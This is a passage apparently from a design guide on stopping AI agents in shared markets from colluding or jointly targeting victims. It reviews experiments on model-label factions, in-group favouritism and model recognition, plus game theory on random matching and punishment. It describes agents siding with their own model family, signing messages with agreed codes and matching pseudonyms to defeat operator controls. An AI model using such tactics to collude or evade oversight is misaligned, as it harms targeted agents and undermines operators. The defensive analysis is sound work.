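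Public records of past targets can lead a new group to expect the same targets. In another of Seidel's experiments, participants ranked 16 fictional people by how likely the group was to exclude them, and earned more the closer they came to the group's ranking. Participants who then learned that two of these people had been among the top five in an earlier experiment moved those two up. Learning that two people had not been in the top five had no significant effect. The participants only predicted exclusion, but an attacker that wants to join the others also has to predict whom they will target.

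Regulators have restricted public information for similar reasons. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements until the European Commission made them stop. A shared attack log that uses real identities would undo the operator's relabelling if agents could match its entries to the candidates in front of them.

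### Fixed, rotating and per-observer pseudonyms

A pseudonym can be the same for all observers or different for each, and it can stay fixed or change between rounds. The table assumes that the candidates look alike apart from their names and that each agent's list has its own order.

| Pseudonym | Within a round | Across rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | All agents can converge on a name | The group can keep attacking the same victim |
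| Shared and rotating | All agents can converge on a name | The victim changes when the names change |
| Per-observer and fixed | Agents coincide only by chance | Each agent can follow an individual on its own |
| Per-observer and rotating | Agents coincide only by chance | No agent can follow an individual by name |

A fixed pseudonym that all the agents see hides a seller's real identity, but they can still use it to pick the same target, just as they could with the real name. Rotating the pseudonyms among sellers spreads the harm. If all the agents attack whoever is called "Alpha", and the operator reassigns the names among eight sellers each round, each seller is the victim in about one round in eight. This helps if sellers can recover from an attack, but does little if one attack puts them out of business.

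Fixed per-observer pseudonyms let an agent avoid a seller that cheated it or return to one that treated it well, without revealing a name for that seller that other agents would recognise. But if several attackers happen to pick the same seller, the overlap persists. If three attackers each keep attacking the first name they saw, they all attack the same seller in one system in 64, and they do so in every round. If the operator redraws the names and orders each round, the same attackers coincide in about one round in 64 in every system, and rarely on the same seller twice in a row.

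Agents can also learn to translate between fixed pseudonyms. If one attacker sees K7 go offline at noon on Tuesday and another sees R2 do the same, they may work out by exchanging messages that both names belong to the same seller, and use that knowledge in every later round. Rotating the pseudonyms each round makes the translation useless by the next one. But it also prevents an agent from recognising a seller that cheated it, so an offender can start afresh each round.

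## Hide which model each agent runs on

An agent that knows another agent runs on the same model can treat it as an ally, even without knowing its name. Agents often learn this by accident. A developer may name an agent "Qwen-reviewer", or the messaging software may put the sender's model in the header. To hide model provenance, the operator removes any mention of the model and its developer from everything that other agents can read, and keeps its own record for audits. Del Giudice and colleagues tested the effect of hiding provenance in groups that combined models from several developers.

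### Factions in Leader Election and Exclusion

The experiments used two games in which 9, 12 or 25 agents have to agree. In Leader Election, the group wins if at least three-quarters of the agents vote for the same leader within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote each round to remove a peer, who leaves if about two-thirds of the remaining agents vote against it. The group wins once it has shrunk to the starting size of its smallest model family, which was between two and five agents. In each round, every agent also sends a short message to two peers of its choice. The whole group wins or loses together, so an agent gains nothing by helping its own family and loses nothing if the others vote it out.

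The agents ran on three to five open-weight model families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM). Some groups saw only agent numbers, while others also saw a family next to each number, as in "agent_0 (Qwen)". The family shown was either the true one or a false one from a shuffled list. In a further version, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names. Each agent also saw its own label. Del Giudice and colleagues ran every version 50 times.

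To find factions, the researchers recorded how often an agent copied a peer's vote after receiving a message from that peer. They used an algorithm to divide each group into clusters of agents that followed one another, then compared the clusters with the labels using adjusted mutual information, a score that is about 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. A set of runs counted as factional only if agents also followed peers with their own label significantly more often than they followed other peers. The ranges below cover all three group sizes, with families of equal and unequal size.

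| Labels the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None (clusters compared with true families) | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled families | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Shuffled colours | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with family labels, true or shuffled, and in none of the 12 without them. Colour labels also divided the agents, so the effect does not depend on what a model has learned about Qwen or Gemma. Each family had at least two colours and each colour covered at least two families, which avoided the overlap that made some of the results with family names harder to interpret. In the colour games with nine agents, the clusters matched the true families no better than chance. The pattern persisted when Del Giudice and colleagues left out Gemma, and when they gave every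 model the same sampling settings.

Labels also made agreement slower and less likely. The table compares groups that saw true family labels with groups that saw none. Tokens are the units of text the agents generated in their messages and reasoning.

| Game | Agents | Extra rounds | Extra tokens | Success without labels | Success with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 42% | 76% | 100% | 96% |
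| Leader Election | 12 | 46% | 82% | 99% | 86% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 38% | 86% | 99% | 84% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 16% | 37% | 100% | 89% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 9% | 35% | 82.5% | 50% |
| Exclusion | 25 | not estimated | 14% | 8% | 0% |

The extra rounds in Exclusion look modest partly because many groups ran into the time limit with or without labels.

Del Giudice and colleagues repeated Leader Election with difficult science questions, where the elected leader's answer became the group's answer. Groups of nine answered correctly 82 per cent of the time without model labels and 75 per cent with them. In one game, a Qwen agent with the right answer voted for a Qwen peer with a wrong one because "Qwen models are usually reliable". It then adopted the wrong answer, and the group elected the peer and got the question wrong.

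### Groups without labels still agree on a victim

Hiding which model each agent ran on removed the factions, but in Exclusion, the closer of the two games to selective targeting, it also made the agents better at agreeing on whom to remove. A group of 12 had to agree on a victim nine or ten times within 20 rounds. Groups without labels succeeded in 82.5 per cent of games, and groups that saw each agent's true model family succeeded in half.

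In the groups without family labels, every agent still had a number that all the others saw and that stayed the same throughout the game. Each round began with the tally of the previous round's votes, so an agent that wanted to vote with the majority only had to pick whoever led the tally. Del Giudice and colleagues did not combine hidden families with hidden tallies or with different names for each observer, so their results do not show how well the agents could have agreed without these aids.

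Family labels may have slowed the groups because the factions blocked one another. Suppose nine agents belong to three equal families, and removing one agent takes six votes. Two families that vote together can remove the third entirely. That leaves three agents against three, in a group still twice its target size. The number of votes needed falls as the group shrinks, but each removal now takes four, so neither side can win a vote unless someone defects.

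In this hypothetical game, the first three removals are selective targeting, with two factions sparing each other and eliminating a third. Some of the published messages suggest similar targeting. One agent labelled Gemma proposed removing agent_2, which was labelled GPT, because this would cut that faction "from 3 to 2 while keeping all other factions at 3". An agent labelled Nemotron also proposed removing agent_2. But the appendices don't count removals by family or by agent number, so they don't show whether labelled groups tended to eliminate one family first, or whether groups without labels began at the top of the list.

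No family in these games was large enough to remove an agent without outside help. The largest had four agents out of nine, four out of 12 or nine out of 25. If one family had eight agents out of 12, it could remove the other four on its own, and its members could see from visible labels whom to spare. Labels could then make targeting easier, and hiding them would matter more. The experiment did not include this case. Its rules also required agents to remove someone every round, so it measured how well they could agree on a victim, not whether they would choose to remove anyone.

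### Favouritism towards a group

People favour their own group even when an experimenter has assigned them to it at random. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated the classic experiment with 64 agents in two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, where a better outcome for one always meant a worse outcome for the other. When only one recipient was from the agent's own group, the choices shifted in that recipient's favour.

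The shift disappeared when the agents read that the other group consisted entirely of humans, but it could return when they doubted this. An operator that hides which model each agent runs on should therefore be careful about also hiding which participants are people, since the agents' restraint depended on knowing this. Marking people as human protected them in this experiment, but it also makes them stand out, and these agents were only dividing points and had no reason to attack anyone.

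*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) argues that experiments in which an agent divides points between two others exaggerate the power of a label, because the agent gives up nothing of its own. Chen placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, let them share points for ten rounds, and then gave each agent one-off decisions about ten points. Favouritism was measured as the points given to a member of the agent's own group minus the points given to a member of the other group. Among the 12 OpenAI models that reacted strongly to a bare label, median favouritism was about 6 points when agents divided the points between two others, and about 2 when they could keep the points for themselves.

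When giving was costly, experience had a larger effect than the label. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds of shared history added 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism. To find out why, Chen replaced the real histories with scripted ones. When the script showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, all 15 models favoured the other side too. Chen concludes that the agents copied the conduct they had seen and used the label to decide which strangers to apply it to. However, the size of the history effect depended on the prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose lowered the effect from 3.77 points to about zero.

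In Exclusion and Leader Election, agents lost nothing by favouring their own family, so Chen's results suggest that labels might divide agents less where they have to give something up to form an alliance. The games also lasted many rounds, which gave agents time to see factional voting and copy it, but some used the labels before there was anything to copy. In the first round of one Exclusion game, an agent that was labelled Nemotron but actually running GPT-OSS planned to coordinate with the other Nemotron agents.

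Chen's most useful test for a designer separated group labels from individual names. When Chen hid the group labels but kept the names, agents still favoured their own group because they remembered who belonged to it. On Claude Haiku 4.5, this favouritism was 6.58 points with familiar names and 0.11 when the same candidates had new ones. New names ended it on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. But when the group labels were visible, new names made practically no difference on 11 of the 15. The operator therefore has to both hide the labels and change the names, since agents can recognise an ally by either.

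Some recent models did not start taking sides during live play. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also shared evenly. But after a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra and Sonnet 5.5 each showed more than 5 points of favouritism, while Opus 5.5 showed 0.83. A population of such models might stay neutral until agents that already take sides join it.

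Hiding groups also does little to protect an individual with a bad public record. When the log showed that one member had cheated, agents on 14 of the 15 models gave that member no points, even though each agent decided alone. They treated the rest of its group much as before.

### When agents treat their own kind as rivals

Agents do not always favour others like themselves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) studied a game in which two models each receive 10 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so for each point a model contributes, it loses 0.2 points and its partner gains 0.8. They told some models they were playing "another AI agent" and others they were playing themselves. In the two-player games the second statement was false, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick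 played Qwen3.

The effect depended on the models' instructions. When both players were instructed to pursue the common good, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, it gave 3.0 points more. Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 broadly followed this pattern; Llama 4 did so less consistently. Long and Teplica suspect that models with cooperative instructions expected an equally capable opponent to exploit them, but the models seldom gave this reason. With reworded prompts and no reminders of the opponent's name, the average differences shrank to 1.3 points or less. In games among four actual copies of Sonnet 4 with the common-good prompt, telling them they were playing copies of themselves raised contributions by up to 2.5 points.

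In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a simulation in which similarity attracted attacks. The agents were hunter-gatherers in a small society, all running on GPT-5-mini, with instructions that made some generous and others selfish. They could usually see one another's moral type. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked other selfish agents first, reasoning that they were the most dangerous competitors because they would never help or share. Killings were rare, and the scarce setting had only four runs.

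A shared label can therefore mark an ally or a rival, and the operator may not know in advance which. Hiding the label prevents agents from using it either way, but they may still infer the same information from each other's behaviour. When Zhou and colleagues hid the moral types, the other agents soon recognised the selfish ones by their aggression, and the selfish type died out in all four runs. It survived in only four of 16 runs when types were visible, so hiding them made no clear difference to its survival.

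### Hidden speakers and partial anonymity

When agents debate, each answers a question, reads its peers' answers and revises its own. The prompt usually tells the agent which answer is its own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied cases where an agent saw one peer's answer that differed from its own. They measured how likely the agent was to adopt the peer's answer (conformity) or keep its own (obstinacy).

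In their mathematical model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and chooses an answer with probability equal to its share of the total. Let a_peer and a_self be the weights on the peer's answer and its own before the exchange. Reading the two answers adds w_peer to one and w_self to the other, so

conformity − obstinacy = [(a_peer − a_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / total weight.

An agent's choice between its own answer and a peer's depends on what it thinks of the two answers and on who gave them. Suppose it starts with weights of 3 on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and 1 on all the others combined. Based on who gave the answers, it then adds 4 to the peer's and 1 to its own, for a total of 11. It adopts the peer's answer with probability 6/11 and keeps its own with probability 4/11, even though it originally preferred its own. If the prompt does not say whose answer is whose,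 the agent has to treat them alike. Adding 2.5 to each keeps the total at 11, and the probabilities become 4.5/11 for the peer's answer and 5.5/11 for its own.

Choi, Zhu and Li compared debates in which agents knew which answer was their peer's with debates in which answers were anonymous, using five models and four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, agents leaned more towards their peer when they knew which answer was the peer's. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on medical questions, the gap between conformity and obstinacy fell from 0.608 to 0.024 when answers were anonymous. The model also abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3 per cent less often, but corrected its own mistakes only 14.9 per cent less often.

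If agents defer to peers in the same way when choosing a victim, the first name proposed could spread quickly, and hiding who sent each proposal might slow it down. The debates do not test this, because their questions had correct answers and they hid who had given an answer, not which model had produced it.

An operator may hide names in one place but leave them in another. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) examined a system in which three language-model "advocates" rate political statements. Each advocate first reads notes from a fact-checking model. If the ratings differ enough, it sees the others' ratings and reasons and can revise its own. Both the notes and the ratings carried the names of the models that wrote them. Dietrich measured how far the advocates moved towards their peers' average with names visible and with names hidden.

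Hiding names only in the ratings changed this movement by less than 0.02 points in all four line-ups of models. Dietrich then hid the fact-checker's name as well, and found that visible names had increased the movement by 0.030, 0.037 and 0.087 points in the three line-ups that used a single model for all advocates, but had reduced it by 0.031 points in the mixed line-up. Dietrich interprets this to mean that names in the two places had opposite effects that cancelled out, so testing only one place would wrongly suggest that the system had no identity bias.

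The warning is sensible, but the data support it only weakly. None of the differences was statistically significant. Both tests included the same version with all names visible, but the Gemini line-up scored 0.407 on it in one test and 0.469 in the other. That gap is larger than the 0.037 that Dietrich attributes to names. A simpler explanation is that the fact-checker's name stayed visible throughout the test that hid only the ratings' names, so that test could not detect the influence of the fact-checker's name, whether or not anything cancelled out.

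Long and Teplica's results are better evidence that opposing biases can hide one another in an average. Across nine combinations of instructions, telling GPT-4o that it faced itself changed its contribution by −2.3 to +3.0 points, but the average change was only +0.3. An operator that looked only at the average would conclude that the name hardly mattered. Operators should therefore compare results separately for agents with different instructions. They should also search all the text each agent receives, including notes from helper models, tool results and error messages, for model names.

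### Recognising a model from its replies

An agent's writing may reveal its model even when every name is removed. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues calculated the probability that each agent's model assigned to its peers' messages. Messages from peers in the same model family were slightly more probable, by at most 0.07 nats per character (a nat is a unit of log-probability). This difference appeared with and without labels, and it followed the true family even when the labels were false.

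The agents' votes hardly depended on these traces of the model in their peers' writing. Del Giudice and colleagues also calculated the probability that each agent's model assigned to copying a peer's vote. Without labels, this probability was almost the same for peers from the same model family as for other peers. The difference was larger when labels were shown, and it depended on the family named in the label.

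One reason may be that the models were unsure which family they belonged to. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked them without showing a label, they answered correctly in 28 of 80 cases. After reading a false label, they repeated it in 186 of 240. An agent that does not know its own family cannot deliberately look for other members of it, although it might still prefer a familiar style.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, gave a model a single reply and asked it to choose from a list the family of the model that wrote it. The replies came from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models and covered mathematics, code, summaries, conversation, politics and moral questions. Many models recognised more than 90 per cent of the replies from their own family.

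That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always names its own family would recognise 100 per cent of them. The study's main measure, the F1 score, also penalises false alarms. It combines recall, the share of a family's replies that the model recognises, with precision, the share of its guesses for that family that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

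If GPT models wrote one reply in five, a model that always answered "GPT" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 score of 0.33. GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 when identifying mathematics written by their own family. The high accuracy may therefore largely reflect the models' tendency to guess their own family.

Models were worse at identifying other families, although GPT was easier to recognise than most. Accuracy averaged 33.8 per cent when the model being identified was released before the guesser's training data ended, and 14.9 per cent when it was released later. Random guessing among five families would be right 20 per cent of the time. Models with stronger reasoning did somewhat better. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may have been trained on far more text from their competitors.

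These were also single guesses by models with no special training, whereas an agent in a long-running market can collect many messages from the same sender. If the agent can tell two model families apart with 60 per cent accuracy from one message, and its errors are independent, the majority verdict over 25 messages will be right about 85 per cent of the time. Changing the senders' names regularly prevents the agent from combining messages in this way. A developer could also train a program to classify samples from each known model. This should work better than untrained guessing, because the program can learn the small, stable differences in wording that Del Giudice and colleagues detected by calculation.

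Agents can also reveal their model. In the games without labels, no message named a model family, but the agents had no reason to name one. An agent that expected other agents from its model family to protect it could say which model it was, or sign its messages with an agreed code, as NorthCoast did with its bids.

### Paraphrasing, fixed formats and numbers

An operator can make it harder for agents to recognize each other's models by restricting what they send one another. Each restriction also removes something useful, so the operator should first hide the names, then use a permutation test on the true model families to check whether agents still side with their own. In the games of Del Giudice and colleagues, agents did not side with their own family once names were hidden, even though they could write freely. If factions remain, the operator has three main options, shown here with an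 invented message from a buyer.

| Restriction | What the recipient reads | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Happy to help! I'd suggest 40 units at $12, though delivery by Friday really is crucial for us." | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | "We offer $12 each for 40 units and need delivery by Friday." | Tone and emphasis |
| Fixed format | Quantity 40, price $12, delivery Friday | How much the deadline matters |
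| Number only | 12 | Everything except the price |

The operator can paraphrase messages by passing each one through the same rewriting model before delivery. This replaces each sender's characteristic phrases and layout with those of the rewriter, and it disrupts codes that depend on exact wording. It also adds a model call for every message, and the rewriter may change an offer or drop a condition. In the example, it turned a suggestion into an offer. The operator should therefore copy prices, dates and quantities unchanged and let the sender check the result.

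Paraphrasing cannot hide a model's identity when the content of its messages reveals it. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, the preferences that Claude models expressed were an important clue to their identity, and reasoning patterns helped to identify DeepSeek models. A faithful paraphrase preserves both. The rewriter could also remove opinions and explanations, but agents would then lose the arguments that help them correct one another's mistakes.

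A fixed format removes free text. Agents fill in a form whose fields accept only listed options or values within a range. Like click-box bidding, this leaves little room for a signature. But the form also limits agents to deals that its designer foresaw. A seller that could deliver half the order by Friday and half on Monday cannot propose this unless the form allows split deliveries.

Agents that exchange only numbers reveal the least about their style, but they are still not anonymous. In Long and Teplica's game with reworded prompts, the models could output only a whole number from 0 to 10. Naming the opponent in the instructions still changed their contributions, so restricting messages is no substitute for hiding labels. The models' choices also differed in recognisable ways. Llama 4 stopped cooperating in the last round whatever its instructions were, while Qwen3 did not. Similarly,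 dividing points evenly hundreds of times in a row would suggest that an agent in Chen's experiments was GPT-6 Astra or one of the recent Claude models.

The operator can blur such patterns by reporting totals instead of individual actions. In a two-player game, each agent can still work out the other's contribution by subtracting its own from the total. With four players, an agent can work out only what the other three contributed together, so it cannot recognise a model by its contributions or single out one that gave too little. It also cannot reward one that gave generously.

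## Randomise which agents meet

Two allied agents that recognise each other may still cheat each other if they seldom meet, because the cheated agent has few chances to retaliate. An operator can make repeat meetings rare by pairing agents at random. How much this weakens an alliance depends on the size of the pool, the number of rounds, and whether agents punish others for cheating a third party.

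### Retaliation by the injured partner

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The arithmetic is the same whether cooperating means that two attackers leave each other alone or that two honest traders keep their word.

If the same two agents meet every round, the relevant payoffs are the same as in the four-agent market described earlier, so cooperation again holds when the discount factor is at least 1/2.

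Now suppose the operator puts N agents in a pool and pairs them by lot each round. The agents recognise one another, and only the injured partner retaliates. Defecting brings 2 extra units now. It costs 2 units in every later meeting with that partner, because the cheat earns 1 instead of 3, but the two meet with a probability of only 1/(N − 1) in each round. The expected loss is

2/(N − 1) × (δ + δ² + …) = 2δ / [(N − 1)(1 − δ)],

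which is at least 2 when δ ≥ (N − 1)/N. With 20 agents the threshold is 0.95, and with 100 it is 0.99.

Software agents may meet these thresholds easily. If δ is the chance that play continues after each round, a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so agents meet the condition if they expect to play at least N rounds. Agents that trade once a minute play 1,440 rounds a day. If they expect to trade for a single day, an injured partner's threat will still work in a pool of 20, or even 1,000. To prevent this, the operator would also have to change the agents' names between rounds.

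### Groups drawn by lot

Selective targeting takes several attackers, so the operator also needs to know how often the draw groups them with the same victim. Suppose the operator randomly divides 40 agents into ten groups of four in each draw. A given victim has 39 × 38 × 37 / 6 = 9,139 equally likely sets of three companions, so three particular agents join it once in 9,139 draws on average. But those three land in a group with any of the other 37 agents once in 247 draws, or about six times a day at one draw a minute.

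Random groups give much less protection against agents that choose the same victim because they run on the same model. Suppose one model fills 20 of the 40 seats and the victim runs on another. Of the 9,139 possible sets of three companions, 1,140 consist entirely of agents running on that model, so the victim faces such a group in about 12.5 per cent of draws. The three agents can choose the same victim even if they have never met before and never meet again.

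| Agents in the pool | Three particular agents join a given victim | Three agents of a model that fills half the seats join it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Once in 455 draws | 12.3% of draws |
| 40 | Once in 9,139 draws | 12.5% of draws |
| 80 | Once in 79,079 draws | 12.5% of draws |

A larger pool therefore makes particular allies less likely to meet, but it doesn't reduce the chance that a group contains agents running on the same model. An operator that knows which model each agent runs on can restrict the draw instead, for example by allowing at most two agents of any model in a group of four.

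Larger groups make it easier for several attackers to meet a victim together. When a pool of 40 agents is randomly divided into groups of eight, three particular agents land in the same group as a given victim about once in 261 draws, 35 times as often as in groups of four. Pairs are safest because a victim meets only one agent at a time, though several agents could still exploit it one after another.

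### Punishment by strangers

Agents that cannot recognise a cheat can still punish it by defecting against everyone. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies pools of players who meet at random, never learn whom they have met and see only what happens in their own matches. Each player cooperates until it sees a defection, then defects forever. One defection therefore spreads through the pool, and the player who started it eventually meets others who defect.

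Four agents with the payoffs above are enough to show how this works. Agent 1 defects against agent 2, and both defect from then on. In the next round they meet each other with probability 1/3. Otherwise each meets one of the two agents that are still cooperating, and from then on all four defect. If V is what agent 1 expects to earn from that next round onwards, then

V = 1/3 × (1 + δV) + 2/3 × [5 + δ/(1 − δ)],

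and cooperation holds if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δV. This simplifies to 2δ² + 3δ − 3 ≥ 0, or δ of at least about 0.69. Four agents that recognise one another and leave retaliation to the injured partner need 0.75. Spreading punishment thus sustains cooperation at a lower discount factor, without anyone knowing a name. Camera and Gioffré (2013), in *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*, derive general formulas for such payoffs.

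The proof depends on whether agent 2 would start defecting against agents that have done nothing wrong. It could instead keep cooperating, which would slow the collapse and let it gain from partners that still cooperate. In the four-agent game, defecting against a cooperator brings 2 units immediately and holding back is worth at most 4/3 of a unit, so agent 2 does defect. In a large pool, holding back can be worth more. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, a set of notes on this literature, explains that Kandori's theorem therefore assumes a heavy loss for anyone who cooperates with a defector, and that this loss must become implausibly large as the pool grows. A single mistake also ends cooperation permanently.

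Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the need for that assumption by adding amnesties. After each round, all players see the same random number and return to cooperation if it is high enough. Rarer amnesties make players more reluctant to defect first, while more frequent ones make them more willing to punish, because holding back would protect less future cooperation.

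Ellison's proof shows that players can have an incentive both to avoid defecting first and to punish once they have seen a defection. The more players are already defecting, the less harm one more does. So if amnesties are just frequent enough to make a player indifferent about defecting first, a player who has already seen a defection will strictly prefer to punish. In the four-agent example with δ = 0.9, punishment would continue after each round with probability 0.69/0.9, or about 0.76. Very patient players can do without the random number by treating the game as several separate games played in turn. With the random number, cooperation also survives occasional independent mistakes.

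### What patient strangers can sustain

Spreading punishment treats everyone alike, so it can keep a whole pool cooperating but cannot let some players defect while requiring others to cooperate. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, show that other strategies can. A folk theorem is a result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Theirs applies to an even number of players, at least four, who know what round it is and see only their partners' actions. For a given pool size, and under a mild condition on the payoffs, it holds when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

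The players in the proof use their moves as a code. To send a 1, a player makes one move for a long stretch and then the other move for just as long; to send a 0, it reverses the order. Players take turns sending messages on a schedule fixed in advance. From time to time, one of them names a past round at random, and the others report what they did and saw in it.

These reports expose a defector even though nobody knows who met whom. Since players meet in pairs, the number of defectors whose partner also defected must be even. If everyone except one player reports, and the reported count is odd, the missing player must have defected against a defector. The same check works for mutual cooperation. If both reported counts are even, the missing player and its partner made different moves, and the remaining reports show which of them defected.

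Deb and colleagues say the construction is much too complicated to describe how people behave, and present it as a test of what is possible. Agents running identical software could follow such a scheme more easily than people could, but somebody would probably have to design it, and the agents would spend many rounds exchanging signals.

Deb and colleagues' theorem also excludes outcomes that require strangers to treat one individual differently when they meet it. For example, everyone cannot cooperate with one player and defect against the rest, because nobody can tell when they have met that player. Agents could still exploit a victim by making it cooperate all the time while they sometimes defect against whomever they meet, but as a group they would usually lose more than they gain. With the payoffs above, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 units and its partner loses 3.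 In a pool of 20 with one victim, the partner is another attacker 18 times out of 19, so each such defection lowers the attackers' combined payoff by an average of 3 × 18/19 − 2, or 0.84 units. If an unusual product or writing style identifies the victim, the attackers can avoid this loss by defecting against the victim alone.

### A few agents that never cooperate

The folk theorem assumes that every player is rational and follows the plan. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky instead consider games in which any player might be a "bad type" that always defects. They assume that players are anonymous and that, for any number n, having n bad players is about as likely as having n + 1. This is true of a large pool in which each player is independently bad with the same fixed probability.

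Suppose five players are bad and a rational player starts to copy them. The pool then behaves as it would with six bad players. Six bad players are nearly as likely as five, so the copier can expect to earn almost as much as bad players do. In equilibrium nobody gains by copying them, so bad players cannot earn much more than rational ones. But in a prisoner's dilemma with random matching, a defector earns more than a cooperator in the same pool. Rational players must therefore defect almost all the time, however patient they are.

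The theorem gives a limit on how often rational players cooperate:

frequency of cooperation ≤ [(1 + c)/c] × Δ.

Here c is a defector's smallest advantage over a cooperator, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Δ measures how much one extra bad player changes the probability distribution of the number of bad players. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, c is 0.2 in a very large pool, so the limit is 6Δ. If such a pool has 100 bad players on average, Δ is about 0.04 and rational players cooperate at most 24 per cent of the time. With an average of ten bad players, the limit is about 75 per cent. With an average of one, it exceeds 100 per cent and so doesn't restrict cooperation.

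This result offers little protection in small pools. In a pool of 40, the limit would still be about 69 per cent if each agent had an even chance of being bad. Some arrangements can be far more fragile than the limit suggests. Ellison noted that a single player who always defects would ruin cooperation based on spreading punishment. An operator could exploit this by adding agents that never keep a truce, but those agents would also cheat honest traders and destroy the traders' trust in each other.

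Cooperation can fail even when players can identify one another. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) extends the result to large pools in which players can reward or punish individuals. For example, voluntary contributions to a public good collapse when bad types never contribute, even if players can direct payments to particular people. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies players who remember one another's identities but rarely meet the same partner twice. A small chance of bad types prevents cooperation when these players can only act, but letting matched partners talk restores it. An operator that relies on random matching should therefore also restrict what partners can tell each other about third parties.

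*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) relates these conditions through the ratio (1 − δ)N/K, where K measures how much information the players receive about one another's actions. As the ratio grows without limit, players can do no better than if they largely ignored the future. Halving the information raises the ratio as much as doubling the pool, so an operator that cannot find more agents can reduce the information instead. The result applies in the limit and does not give a safe ratio for a pool of 40.

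### Experiments with changing partners

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested whether people cooperate with strangers when cooperation is theoretically possible. Groups of 6 or 14 played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9. Some players kept one anonymous partner for the whole game, while others were randomly rematched every round. Duffy and Ochs chose the payoffs so that punishment spreading from player to player could sustain full cooperation even with random partners. Everyone could also see the random number that decided whether the game continued, so players could have used it to coordinate when to stop punishing and cooperate again.

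Players began similarly under both arrangements. As they gained experience, cooperation became the norm with fixed partners, while defection quickly became the norm with random partners. Some randomly matched players were still willing to cooperate if others did, and a few tried to persuade their group to cooperate again. When Duffy and Ochs switched a cooperative group from fixed to random partners, cooperation broke down immediately, and the opposite switch restored it. Neither smaller groups nor information about an opponent's past actions or earnings made much difference.

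This is good evidence that random matching weakens cooperation in pairs, because the same people changed their behaviour when the matching changed. People may have failed to use the available strategies because those strategies stop working when even a small share of players stick to a fixed way of playing (Heller and Mohlin, 2018, *Observations on Cooperation*). The evidence is less clear for larger groups, which matter more for targeting. Duffy and Ochs cite a review by Andreoni and Croson of experiments in which several people contribute to a common pot for a known number of rounds. Changing the group members had no consistent effect on contributions.

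### Pricing algorithms with unfamiliar rivals

Learning algorithms may depend on a particular partner even when they have no concept of one. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of sellers with Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation and updates the table after every round. Each seller saw both prices from the previous round. Eschenbaum and colleagues measured the result with a collusion index:

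(actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint monopoly profit − competitive profit).

After training, the index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. Eschenbaum and colleagues then stopped the learning and paired each seller with one from a different training run. Costs and demand were the same, but the index fell to about 0 and stayed there however long the sellers played. When the new rival's costs also differed from the old one's, the index fell by 72 per cent on average.

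Each pair of sellers had learned to punish price cuts in its own way, so two pairs could reach the same high price but respond quite differently when someone undercut it. When sellers from different pairs met, neither responded as the other had learned to expect, and their prices settled at a different level.

New partners did not prevent collusion permanently. When the sellers continued to learn, they partly colluded from the start and eventually returned to a fairly high collusion index. Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt that such slow relearning would be practical in a real market; the original training had taken over two million rounds on average. An operator that reshuffles sellers should check how fast they relearn to collude as well as how far prices fall initially.

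Collusion also became more robust when Eschenbaum and colleagues gave the sellers less information. Sellers that saw only their own previous price could not learn to respond to a particular rival's behaviour. In some settings, they learned simpler strategies that kept prices high even with unfamiliar partners. Hiding rivals' prices could make random matching less effective if it leads all the agents to learn the same simple rule.

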